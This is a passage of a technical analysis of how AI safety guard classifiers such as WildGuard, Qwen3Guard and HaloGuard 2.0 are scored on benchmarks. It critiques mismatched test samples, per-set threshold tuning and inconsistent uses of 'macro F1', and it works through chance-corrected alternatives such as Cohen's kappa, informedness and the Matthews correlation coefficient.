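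XSTest's prompts sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, and Rao and colleagues collected 446 responses to them. The text of their paper describes 368 of these responses as harmful and 78 as benign, but its table of statistics has the numbers the other way round. The error rates in *HaloGuard 2.0* show that the table is right, so 17.5% of the responses are harmful. The paper's guard missed 6.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones. Those rates give the published F1 of 85.4 if 78 responses are harmful, but would give about 96 if 368 were.

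The next table uses the counts from Rao and colleagues, except for Aegis 2.0, whose share comes from *HaloGuard 2.0*. The guards' scores are from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

| Response set | Harmful responses | Flags everything | LlamaGuard4 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 273 of 602 | 62.4 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 1,000 of 2,000 | 66.7 | 42.5 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
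| BeaverTails | 1,733 of 3,021 | 72.9 | 68.6 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% of 813 | 65.3 | 63.7 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| XSTest | 78 of 446 | 29.8 | 88.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 299 of 1,766 | 29.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 78.9 |
| Average | | 54.4 | 68.9 | 81.4 | 83.6 |

The leading guards score far above the baseline on five of the six sets, so their high averages reflect real ability. LlamaGuard4 scores below the baseline on three sets, although its average is still 14.5 points above the baseline's.

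Of the twelve classifiers that Rao and colleagues tested on SafeRLHF, only GPT-4 (67.9) and BeaverDam (72.1) reached the baseline. The other ten may still be useful, because guards of very different quality can have the same F1. When half of the responses are harmful, WildGuard's F1 of 64.2 could come from catching 47% of the harmful responses with no false alarms. It could also come from catching 95% of them and flagging every harmless response, which would be slightly worse than guessing.

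An early version of HaloGuard 2.0 is a clearer case because its error rates are known. On BeaverTails, it caught 67.5% of the harmful responses and flagged 26.0% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was 72.3, slightly below the 72.9 it would have scored by flagging every response.

SafeRLHF is so hard in this version because Rao and colleagues kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, and included both. A guard that uses only the prompt will flag both responses or neither, so it flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate and cannot score above 66.7. Guards sometimes do this. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that an early version of its guard flagged the unsafe response and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of 332 such pairs written for the test.

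A guard's score can differ greatly between versions of SafeRLHF. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) compared a filter for Arabic and English with several older guards on the same test sets. On the full SafeRLHF test set, which has 16,422 prompt-response pairs, WildGuard scored 93, against 64.2 on the smaller sample. On the other four sets, the paper's scores for WildGuard were within about a point and a half of the original ones, so a different metric or a faulty copy of the guard does not seem to explain the gap.

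The jump from 64 to 93 is too large to come only from a different share of harmful responses. With the same recall and false positive rate on both versions, WildGuard would have to flag at least 84% of the harmless responses to produce both scores. So the full set must contain easier items, different labels or both. Pairs in which both responses are safe, or both unsafe, would be easier for a guard that relies on the prompt.

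This makes some comparisons in recent papers doubtful. Zaratiana and colleagues report 84.5 on SafeRLHF for their own guard, next to copied scores of 42.5 to 70.5 for the others. If their sample was closer to the full set than to the balanced one, the lead is weak evidence that their guard is better. The SafeRLHF scores also affect the ranking. Their guard averages 82.7 over four response sets, just ahead of WildGuard's 82.4, but without SafeRLHF it averages 82.1 and WildGuard averages 88.5.

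*HaloGuard 2.0* has the same problem on two sets. Its HarmBench sample has 400 responses, half of them unsafe, while the older one has 602. Its guard leads on HarmBench and SafeRLHF and trails the best guard on each of the other four sets. It averages 83.63 over all six, compared with 83.57 for Qwen3Guard-8B. On the four sets where the samples seem to match, it averages about 81 and Qwen3Guard-8B about 86. The HaloGuard model's task is harder, since it has to judge a response while the language model is still writing it, but the paper's claim to the highest average rests on scores from different samples.

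### Choosing a threshold for each test set

Published averages also depend on how the developers chose their thresholds. For example, Qwen3Guard has strict and loose modes, which differ only in how they treat "controversial" items. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the score for both modes on every set, but its average uses whichever mode did better on each set.

The first three rows below are for the finished 8B model. The other four are for the 4B model at an earlier stage of training, which the Qwen Team also trained without the "controversial" label to test the label's effect. The averages for single modes and for the 4B model are calculated from the scores for the individual sets.

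| Model and mode | ToxicChat | OpenAI Mod. | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| 8B, better mode for each set | 82.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| 4B, no "controversial" label | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 87.7 | 85.8 |
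| 4B, strict | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 88.5 | 85.6 |
| 4B, loose | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| 4B, better mode for each set | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 88.5 | 89.4 |

The 8B model averages about 86 in either mode, and choosing the mode for each set adds almost four points. Neither mode of the 4B model has a better average than the plain version without the third label. The label improves the average only when somebody who knows the answers picks the mode for each set.

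In its defence, the Qwen Team argues that the test sets follow different safety policies. It says Aegis's labellers were stricter than OpenAI Moderation's, so no single cut-off between safe and unsafe can be right for both. The team plots precision and recall for several guards and notes that WildGuard fits Aegis well but is too restrictive on OpenAI Moderation. It suggests that some test builders let borderline prompts through because they trusted the model to answer safely, while others wanted to stop any risky prompt before it reached the model.

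Prevalence might explain the pattern instead. Loose mode does better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, the two sets with the smallest harmful shares, and strict mode does better on the rest. An extra flag on a borderline prompt is more likely to be a false alarm when most prompts are harmless, so one would expect roughly this pattern even if every set had the same policy.

But prevalence cannot be the whole explanation. If a guard's error rates stay fixed, its F1 rises with the harmful share. The 8B model scores 82.8 on ToxicChat in loose mode, so with the same error rates it would score at least 82.8 on Aegis, where the harmful share is five times as high, but it scores 76.0. It must therefore miss a larger share of harmful prompts on Aegis or flag a larger share of harmless ones. This would happen if the Aegis labellers counted many borderline prompts as harmful, so the Qwen Team's explanation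 is probably right, though incomplete.

The 90.0 may still not be a fair score to compare with the other guards' averages, because those guards used one setting for all the sets, and some of them would also gain from a choice of thresholds. The average of the better modes is a reasonable estimate for an operator who knows which policy applies and picks the right mode. But operators have to choose without knowing the correct labels, and a service with mixed traffic may have no single policy that fits.

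The choice of mode makes almost no difference to scores on responses. The 8B model averages 83.6 over seven response sets in strict mode and 83.9 with the better mode for each set. This fits the Qwen Team's observation that harmfulness labels vary more between sets for prompts than for responses.

Other papers have copied only the strict scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists Qwen3Guard-8B at 86.2 and its own small model at 90.9. It names PolyGuard-Qwen, at 87.0, as the strongest of the older guards, 3.9 points behind the small model. With the better mode for each set, Qwen3Guard-8B would score 90.0, only 0.9 points behind. Using a single mode is more careful, but a reader who sees 90.0 in one paper and 86.2 in another could easily think one is a mistake.

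*HaloGuard 2.0* finds that setting a separate threshold for each of the six sets raises its guard's average score by about three points. Its developers rejected this approach because a deployed guard "cannot know which distribution a request comes from". They instead used one rule for all six sets, which flags a response when the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.975 on one token or 0.70 on two in a row.

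The developers chose those two numbers by searching on the test sets. To see how much this helped, they split each set in half, chose the rule on one half and scored it on the other. The average was 83.3, compared with 83.6 when they used the same data for both. Choosing one rule for all the sets on the test data therefore raised the average by about 0.3 points, roughly a tenth of the gain from choosing a separate rule for each set. The split does not remove every advantage, because the developers had also studied the guard's errors on these six sets when they designed its corrective training data.

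Fatehkia and colleagues tuned their filter's cut-offs on training data, without using any test labels. The filter rates responses from 1 (harmful) to 5 (harmless), and they gave each version the single cut-off that maximized its F1 on that data. They then repeated the tests with the cut-off at 3, the middle of the scale. For the smallest version, whose tuned cut-off was 3.3, average F1 on the English sets fell from 83 to 81. The 2B version, whose tuned cut-off was 3.1, stayed at 84.

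They also ran a threshold search for ShieldGemma, which gives a probability instead of a label. The best thresholds were 0.14 for the 2B model and 0.17 for the 9B model, far below the 0.5 that a user might try first. Anyone who copies a ShieldGemma score therefore needs to know which threshold produced it. *HaloGuard 2.0* found two very different published scores for ShieldGemma-9B on responses in 17 languages, 46.8 and 31.8, although the same two papers gave each of four other guards scores within two points of each other. Different thresholds are a likely explanation, but not a certain one, because the samples also differed slightly.

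### Different meanings of "macro F1"

Averaging F1 over the harmful and harmless classes limits the credit a classifier gets for guessing. But guard papers often use "macro F1" to mean something else, so a score with that name may not limit this credit.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, the macro F1 of 83.6 for English is the average of six harmful-class F1 scores, one for each test set. On XSTest, the guard made about 20 false alarms and 5 misses, which gives an F1 of 85.4 for the harmful class and 96.5 for the harmless class. The average of the two classes would be 91.0, but only the harmful-class score of 85.4 goes into the macro F1.

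An average of F1 scores over test sets also differs from the F1 for all the responses pooled. In the same paper, the pooled precision of 84.1% and recall of 80.5% give an F1 of 82.3. SafeRLHF supplies almost half of the 12,347 responses, so it counts for much more in the pooled figure than in the average, where it has only a sixth of the weight.

Rao and colleagues call their metric simply F1. Zaratiana and colleagues say that they report macro-averaged F1 and that this is the standard protocol from WildGuard, but their guard's score of 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests cannot be an average over classes. That set has no harmless prompts, so a guard that labels even one prompt harmless gets a harmless-class F1 of zero and a class average of at most 50. They too seem to be using harmful-class F1 and averaging it over test sets.

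For multilingual tests, "macro" usually means an average over languages. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 has a macro F1 of 83.1 over 17 languages, and *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 86.1 for its smaller model. Such averages can hide serious faults in individual languages. For Indic languages, that smaller model had an F1 of 66.2, flagging 68.5% of the harmless prompts and missing 5.8% of the harmful ones. These figures imply that about 43% of the prompts were harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of about 60, only 6 points lower.

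A few papers use a more general name, such as "overall F1". *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an overall F1 of 84.9 across 16 benchmarks for its 3-billion-parameter guard, the same as for OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The two guards' scores are much further apart on individual sets. On Aegis 2.0 responses, the smaller guard scores 87.2 and the larger one 75.2, according to figures that *HaloGuard 2.0* copied from the Shieldstral paper. Flagging every response in that set would score 65.3.

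## How chance correction removes credit for guessing

An F1 score means little until the reader knows what guessing would have scored on the same messages. Chance correction builds that comparison into the metric. Warrens (2011), in *Chance-corrected measures for 2x2 tables that coincide with weighted kappa*, writes the usual recipe as

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{S - E}{1 - E}$$

where $S$ is the observed score, $E$ is the score expected from chance, and 1 is the best possible score. Guessing then gets 0, a perfect classifier gets 1, and a negative score means worse than guessing.

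The result depends on what kind of guessing counts as chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025) defines chance as a fair coin toss for each item, which gets half the decisions right on average, whatever the prevalence. The example guard, which catches 80 of 100 harmful messages and flags 45 of 900 harmless ones, has an accuracy of 0.935, and this correction would lower it to 0.87. But a guard that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.90 and would still score 0.80. For this reason, a guard is usually compared with a guesser who flags messages at random at the same rate as the guard, which is 12.5% in this example.

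### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure agreement between two human raters. For a guard, the test set's labels take the place of one rater. The metric applies the recipe to accuracy. A guesser with flag rate $b$ is right about a share $\pi b$ of the messages by flagging harmful ones and a share $(1-\pi)(1-b)$ by passing harmless ones, so

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - E}{1 - E}, \qquad E = \pi b + (1-\pi)(1-b)$$

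In the example, $E$ is 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.80, and kappa is 0.135/0.20 = 0.675. Guessing would get 800 of the 1,000 messages right on average, and the guard gets 135 more right than that, out of a possible 200 more. *Measuring agreement among several raters* interprets kappa the same way for human raters, as their agreement beyond chance divided by the agreement beyond chance that perfectly agreeing raters would reach. The guard that flags nothing has an expected accuracy of 0.90, the same as its actual accuracy, so its kappa is 0.

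Kappa is also what F1 turns into after chance correction. Warrens proves this for a family of scores that includes accuracy, F1 and the F1 of the harmless class. For F1 the steps are short. Let $D$ be the share of all messages that are harmful and flagged, minus the share $\pi b$ that guessing would give. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi b}{\pi + b} + \frac{2D}{\pi + b}$$

The left-hand term is the F1 of random flagging. For the example guard, the two terms are 0.111 and 0.600, which add up to its F1 of 0.711. Subtracting 0.111 from that F1 and dividing by 0.889 (1 − 0.111) gives 0.675, the same as kappa.

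At 80% prevalence, with the same recall and false positive rate, the guard's F1 is 0.883. Flagging the same number of messages at random would score 0.717 on average, so 0.166 of the guard's F1 is above chance.

The choice of positive class no longer matters either. The harmless-class F1 of 0.963 has an expected value of 0.887 by chance, and correcting it gives 0.675 again. Correcting the macro-F1 of 0.837 also gives 0.675.

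### Informedness and balanced accuracy

The calculation of informedness starts from recall. A random guesser with flag rate $b$ catches a share $b$ of the harmful messages. The example guard has a flag rate of 0.125 and a recall of 0.80, so its recall is 0.80 − 0.125 = 0.675 higher than that of a guesser with the same flag rate.

Applying the recipe literally would mean dividing this by $1-b$, which gives 0.771, but that division can give a perfect score to a guard that flags most harmless messages. Suppose another guard catches all 100 harmful messages and also flags 800 of the 900 harmless ones, or 89%. Its recall is 1 and its flag rate is 0.90, so its corrected recall would be 0.10/0.10, or 1.

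Informedness instead uses the gain of a perfect guard. A perfect guard flags only the harmful messages, so its flag rate is $\pi$ and its recall beats guessing by $1-\pi$. This gives the formula that Powers uses:

$$J = \frac{\text{TPR} - b}{1-\pi}$$

The example guard gets 0.675/0.9 = 0.75, and the one that blocks nearly everything gets 0.10/0.9 = 0.11.

There is a simpler way to calculate $J$. The flag rate is a weighted average of the two rates, $b = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$. Substituting this into the numerator gives

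$$\text{TPR} - b = (1-\pi)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

so $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, or 0.80 − 0.05 in the example. Prevalence has dropped out. The invented guard from the prompt test sets, with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, had F1 scores from 69.5 to 92.1 on the four sets that contain both classes. Its $J$ is 0.80 on all four.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless messages passed, here (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875. A guesser that flags messages at random at rate $b$ scores $(b + 1 - b)/2$, which is 0.5 whatever the rate. Subtracting this chance score and dividing by the largest possible gain over it gives (0.875 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.75, which equals $J$. Balanced accuracy is $J$ rescaled to $(J+1)/2$, so the two always rank guards in the same order. Opitz, who calls balanced accuracy macro recall, shows that guessing scores $1/n$ when there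 are $n$ classes. On macro-F1, guessing scores at most $1/n$, so some ways of guessing beat others on macro-F1 but not on balanced accuracy.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 cases, of which 1% are positive. A rule that never predicts the positive class has an accuracy of 0.990, which is higher than the 0.949 of a screening model with the same recall and false positive rate as the example guard. Balanced accuracy ranks the model higher, with 0.875 for the model and 0.500 for the rule.

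### Three ways to read Informedness

On a plot of recall against the false positive rate, random guessers lie on the diagonal, because they flag harmful and harmless messages at the same rate. $J$ is a guard's vertical distance above that line. The example guard is at a height of 0.80 and the diagonal below it is at 0.05, so its $J$ is 0.75.

Powers defines Informedness as the probability that a prediction is informed and not a guess. If a guard correctly classifies a share $J$ of both harmful and harmless messages without guessing, and flags the rest at random with probability $g$, its recall is $J + (1-J)g$ and its false positive rate is $(1-J)g$. Informedness is the difference between the two, which is exactly $J$. The example guard's results match those expected from a guard that classified 75% of messages correctly without guessing and flagged a fifth of the others at random. Real guards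 probably do not divide messages so neatly, so the comparison describes equivalent performance rather than how they work.

*The Problem with Kappa* (Powers, 2012) tests several metrics on mixtures of informed decisions and guesses. In each of the three cases below, 15% of the decisions are informed.

| Share positive | Guesses that say "positive" | F1 | Informedness | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
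| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 83.0% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 20% | 47.0% | 15% | 8% |

Informedness recovers the 15% in every case, while F1 ranges from 47% to 83% for the same level of ability. Kappa removes the credit for guessing, but it is lower in the last case because the guard flags far fewer items than there are positives.

The third reading treats each prediction as a bet. In Opitz's version, each prediction costs one unit, and a correct one pays the total number of items divided by the number in that item's class. For the 1,000 messages, correctly calling a message harmful pays 10 units and correctly calling one harmless pays about 1.11. The example guard stakes 1,000 units and collects 800 for the harmful messages and 950 for the harmless ones. Its profit is 750 units, or 0.75 per bet, which is its $J$. A guard that flags everything collects 1,000 and breaks even,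 as does one that flags nothing. Powers compares this to multiple-choice exams in which wrong answers lose enough marks for guessing to earn nothing on average.

### Markedness and Matthews correlation

Markedness applies the same idea to precision. Random flagging has a precision of $\pi$ at any flag rate, so the example guard beats it by 0.64 − 0.10 = 0.54. The denominator is $1-b$:

$$\text{Markedness} = \frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{1-b} = \frac{0.54}{0.875} = 0.617$$

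This is the formula for $J$ with the labels and the flags exchanged, so prevalence and flag rate swap places. It equals the share of flagged messages that are harmful (64%) minus the share of passed messages that are harmful (2.3%), which is 0.617. Informedness is the share of harmful messages that the guard flagged minus the share of harmless ones that it flagged.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between labels and flags when each is written as 1 or 0. In counts,

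$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TN+FN)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)}}$$

which gives 67,500/99,216 = 0.680 in the example. Powers connects it to the other two metrics through regression. $J$ is the slope of the best-fitting line for predicting the flag from the label, Markedness is the slope for predicting the label from the flag, and a correlation is always the geometric mean of two such slopes. Here, that is the square root of 0.75 × 0.617.

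The product of $J$ and Markedness is positive even when both are negative, so its square root loses the sign, and MCC takes the sign of $J$. Reversing every decision of the example guard would give a $J$ of −0.75, a Markedness of −0.617 and an MCC of −0.680.

### One numerator, four denominators

All four metrics measure the same surplus, $D$, on different scales. The example guard caught 80 harmful messages in 1,000, and a guesser with the same flag rate would catch 12.5, so $D$ is 67.5 in 1,000, or 0.0675. Powers writes each metric as $D$ divided by some combination of prevalence and flag rate. Since $D = \pi(1-\pi)J$, each can also be written in terms of $J$.

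| Metric | $D$ divided by | In terms of π, b and J | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness | π(1−π) = 0.0900 | J | 0.750 |
| Markedness | b(1−b) = 0.1094 | J · π(1−π) / (b(1−b)) | 0.617 |
| MCC | √[π(1−π) · b(1−b)] = 0.0992 | J · √[π(1−π) / (b(1−b))] | 0.680 |
| Cohen's kappa | [π(1−b) + b(1−π)] / 2 = 0.1000 | 2π(1−π)J / (π + b − 2πb) | 0.675 |

Kappa and MCC are so close because their denominators are both averages of the same two numbers, $\pi(1-b)$ and $b(1-\pi)$, which are 0.0875 and 0.1125 in the example. Kappa uses the ordinary average, while MCC uses the geometric mean. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so MCC is at least as high as kappa for any guard that beats guessing, as Opitz also notes.

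### Random flagging scores zero

Suppose a guard flags $k$ of the $N$ messages at random. On average, $\pi k$ of the flagged messages are harmful, out of $\pi N$ in the set, so expected recall is $k/N$. By the same argument, the expected false positive rate is $(1-\pi)k$ divided by $(1-\pi)N$, which is also $k/N$. The expected value of $J$ is therefore zero.

The formula for kappa in the table multiplies $J$ by a factor that depends only on prevalence and the flag rate. Both are fixed once $k$ is fixed, so expected kappa is also zero. Because this is true for every $k$, it also holds for a guard that tosses a coin for each message, even though the number of messages it flags varies. The same reasoning applies to Markedness and MCC as long as the guard flags at least one message and passes at least one.

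Random guessing gives a $J$ of zero only on average, and a single run can score above zero by luck. On the 1,000 example messages, a guard that flags half at random will have a $J$ within about 0.05 of zero roughly two times in three. A small positive score on a small test set is therefore weak evidence of skill.

The correction removes the incentive that Powers found in part-of-speech tagging. Software that always calls "water" a noun has a $J$ of zero, while the tagger that uses the surrounding words has a $J$ of 0.80. On BeaverTails, the early version of HaloGuard 2.0 had a slightly lower F1 than flagging everything, but its $J$ is 0.415, compared with zero for flagging everything.

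### Extreme flag rates and test sets with one class

Some of the metrics divide by zero when a guard gives every message the same label. The table shows the extremes for the 1,000-message set.

| Guard | F1 | J | Markedness | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.182 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Flags one message, which is harmful | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.901 | 0.095 | 0.018 |

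Markedness and MCC are undefined for a guard that flags every message, because both depend on the share of passed messages that are harmless, and no messages pass. Most software returns 0 instead. Baygin and colleagues found that version 1.9.1 of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, returns an MCC of 0 for a rule that never predicts the positive class, and Powers also treats such cases as 0.

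The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is undefined when a guard flags every message, and by convention it is set to zero. This is sensible for a test set with both harmful and harmless messages. Suppose a test set has 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and a guard flags all but one, which it picks at random. Its MCC is 0.011 if the unflagged message is harmless and −0.095 if it is harmful. The unflagged message is harmless nine times in ten, so the average MCC is zero.

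The last row shows that Markedness, like precision, is a poor target on its own.

When the test set contains only harmful messages, a false positive rate can't be calculated, so $J$ is undefined for any guard, and so is MCC. Kappa is 0 for every guard that misses at least one message. OpenAI's moderation service caught 12 of the 239 HarmBench prompts, which gives it a kappa of 0. A guard that caught 99 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests would also have a kappa of 0, because a guesser that flagged 99 of them would catch just as many. If the guard caught all 100, kappa would be 0/0.

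These blanks and zeros mean that the set contains no evidence about whether a guard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A paper that reported $J$ would have to leave SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench out of its average and print recall for them separately. Printing "undefined" is also better than accepting a library's zero, because a zero could make a guard that caught every prompt appear to have no skill.

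### Fleiss's version of kappa

The agreement figures for the WildGuardTest labels were Fleiss' kappa, which defines chance differently. Cohen's version gives each rater a separate coin. In Fleiss's version, which for two raters is the same as an older measure called Scott's pi, the raters share one coin that says "harmful" at their average rate. For a guard and a set of labels, this is $m = (\pi+b)/2$, and expected accuracy is

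$$E = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

In the example, $m$ is 0.1125 and $E$ is 0.8003, so the result is 0.674, compared with 0.675 for Cohen's version. The two scores are close because the guard's flag rate is close to the prevalence.

Fleiss's version of kappa assumes that all raters guess "positive" at the same rate. This makes sense for the WildGuardTest annotators, who were all doing the same job and none of whom was the authority on the right answer. It makes less sense for a guard and the labels used to grade it, and it lets random flagging score below zero. Powers shows that when 80% of items are positive and a guesser flags 20% at random, Fleiss's version gives −0.36, while Cohen's kappa and Informedness give 0. On the 1,000 example messages, a guard that flags everything would get −0.82 and one that flags nothing would get −0.05, although neither uses any information about the messages. Fleiss's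 version therefore partly measures how far the flag rate is from the prevalence, so papers that report "kappa" for a guard should name the version.

### When flag rate equals prevalence

All of these metrics agree if the guard flags exactly as many messages as are harmful. Setting $b = \pi$ in the formulas above makes the factor in Markedness and MCC equal to 1. Kappa becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{2\pi(1-\pi)J}{2\pi - 2\pi^2} = J$$

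and the average rate in Fleiss's version is $\pi$, so it gives the same value as Cohen's.

Suppose the operator of the example guard raises the threshold until it flags 100 messages, of which 75 are harmful. It then misses 25 harmful messages and wrongly flags 25 harmless ones. Informedness, Markedness, MCC and both versions of kappa are all 0.722, while precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. F1 is higher than the chance-corrected metrics because it includes credit for guessing. When the number of flagged messages equals the number of harmful ones, as it does here, F1 equals $\pi + (1-\pi)J$. With the same $J$ and equal numbers of flagged and harmful messages, F1 would be 0.944 on a set that is 80% harmful.

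Baygin and colleagues give a series of examples that meet this condition, each with 90 true positives, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and a different number of true negatives. F1 is always 0.900. MCC and kappa match to three decimals in each example, and $J$ would too. With no true negatives, they are −0.100, because the classifier flagged every negative item but only 90% of the positive ones. They rise to 0.400 with 10 true negatives, 0.809 with 100 and 0.899 with 10,000.

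As a rule of thumb, Powers recommends setting the flag rate equal to the prevalence when nothing is known about how serious each type of error is. Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged only 13.4% of the Taiwanese prompts, although 20% were harmful. Its published error counts give an Informedness ($J$) of 0.54, a kappa of 0.61, an MCC of 0.63 and a Markedness of 0.74. Informedness is the lowest of the four here, but it was the highest for the example guard, which flagged too many messages instead of too few.

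## Where Informedness, Matthews correlation and kappa disagree

All the chance-corrected metrics give a random guesser zero on average, but they can disagree about which of two useful classifiers is better. Collot and colleagues give an example with two judges that check language model responses for safety violations. Both were tested on the same 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The scores below are calculated from the counts and rounded to three decimals.

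| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (TP) | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed (FN) | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms (FP) | 133 | 69 |
| Correctly passed (TN) | 784 | 848 |
| F1 | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| Informedness (J) | 0.614 | 0.491 |

Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B and raises 64 more false alarms. F1 and kappa rank B first, J ranks A first by a wide margin, and their MCCs are almost equal. If B had caught one more violation, its MCC would have been 0.432, higher than A's. Kappa is F1 after chance correction, so removing the credit for guessing does not change the ranking here.

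In their second example, two judges check whether responses keep to a required format, and 200 of the 1,000 items are positive. Judge A catches 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and judge B catches 40 with none. This time J (0.225 against 0.200), kappa (0.298 against 0.286) and F1 (0.370 against 0.333) all rank A first. MCC ranks B first, by 0.408 to 0.353, because B's lack of false alarms gives it a much higher Markedness. Kappa and MCC can therefore rank classifiers in opposite orders, even though they were almost equal for the example guard in the previous section.

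### The effect of prevalence

The next table again uses the invented guard from the prompt test sets, which catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones. Only the mix of harmful and harmless messages changes.

| Share harmful | Precision | F1 | J | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
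| 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

J stays at 0.80 throughout. MCC and kappa fall when either class becomes rare, while F1 falls only when harmful messages become rare. When 1% of messages are harmful, kappa nearly equals F1 because guessing adds little to F1, so the correction for chance is small.

J's stability is useful for judging the guard itself, which is the same in every row. But J doesn't measure how many flags are false alarms. When 1% of messages are harmful, eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, yet J is still 0.80. J is also stable only if the error rates are. If the harmful messages in a new test set are harder to recognize, recall and J will both fall.

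Prevalence also explains much of the disagreement over the two judges. If their error rates stay fixed while the share of violations varies, J ranks A first at every prevalence. Calculations from the published counts show that MCC ranks A first when violations exceed about 7% of the set, F1 when they exceed about 11.5%, and kappa when they exceed about 14.5%. The actual share was 8.3%, so MCC ranked A first but F1 and kappa did not. Adding enough violations to the test set would have changed the winner on F1 and kappa without either judge improving.

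Opitz describes removing this dependence by reweighting the test set so that every class counts equally. Accuracy then becomes balanced accuracy, and kappa becomes J. Judge A would then rank first on both kappa (0.61 to 0.49) and MCC (0.62 to 0.53). MCC does not become J, because it still depends on how many items each judge flags.

### The effect of the flag rate

The example guard has a J of 0.75. Other guards could behave very differently and still reach the same J on the same 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages.

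| Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Flag rate | J | MCC | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 7.5% | 0.75 | 0.854 | 0.844 | 0.857 |
| 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.680 | 0.675 | 0.711 |
| 90 | 135 | 22.5% | 0.75 | 0.539 | 0.482 | 0.554 |
| 100 | 225 | 32.5% | 0.75 | 0.480 | 0.375 | 0.471 |

J gives the same score to a guard that misses a quarter of the harmful messages but never raises a false alarm and to one that catches every harmful message but blocks a quarter of the harmless ones. Few operators would consider them equally good. MCC, kappa and F1 are all much higher for the guard with no false alarms. F1 can rise when extra flags are made at random, yet in this table it falls with every step, even though the extra flags catch some harm.

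MCC makes less sense on a test set with equal classes. Take three guards with a J of 0.75 on 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages. The first catches 75% of the harmful messages and flags no harmless ones, the second catches 87.5% and flags 12.5%, and the third catches 100% and flags 25%. Kappa is 0.75 for all three, but MCC is 0.750 for the second and 0.775 for the other two. Opitz objects that MCC favours classifiers with uneven flag rates whatever the class sizes are, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. The 0.025 difference here is small, but it could easily be larger than the gap between two leading guards.

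### Rescoring HaloGuard 2.0

*HaloGuard 2.0* is one of the few guard reports to give error rates for each test set, so a reader can calculate the other metrics. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the share of harmful responses, the miss rate and the false positive rate.

| Response set | Harmful | Missed | False positive rate | F1 | J | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
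| HarmBench | 50.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 96.4 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| XSTest | 17.5% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 85.4 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 7.9% | 27.0% | 83.5 | 0.651 | 0.660 | 0.647 |
| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 83.0 | 0.623 | 0.618 | 0.617 |
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 21.1% | 17.7% | 81.7 | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.607 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 30.1% | 4.9% | 71.9 | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.665 |

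The guard's F1 is almost ten points lower on WildGuardTest than on any other set, but its J, MCC and kappa are slightly higher there than on BeaverTails or SafeRLHF. The low F1 comes largely from the set's mix of harmful and safe responses. The guard's F1 on WildGuardTest would have been about 59 instead of 71.9 if its error rates there had matched those on SafeRLHF.

The lead over the other two sets is too small to rely on, because WildGuardTest has only about 280 harmful responses and its J could easily be off by 0.03 in either direction. The rescoring does show that the ten-point gap in F1 is not evidence of a special weakness.

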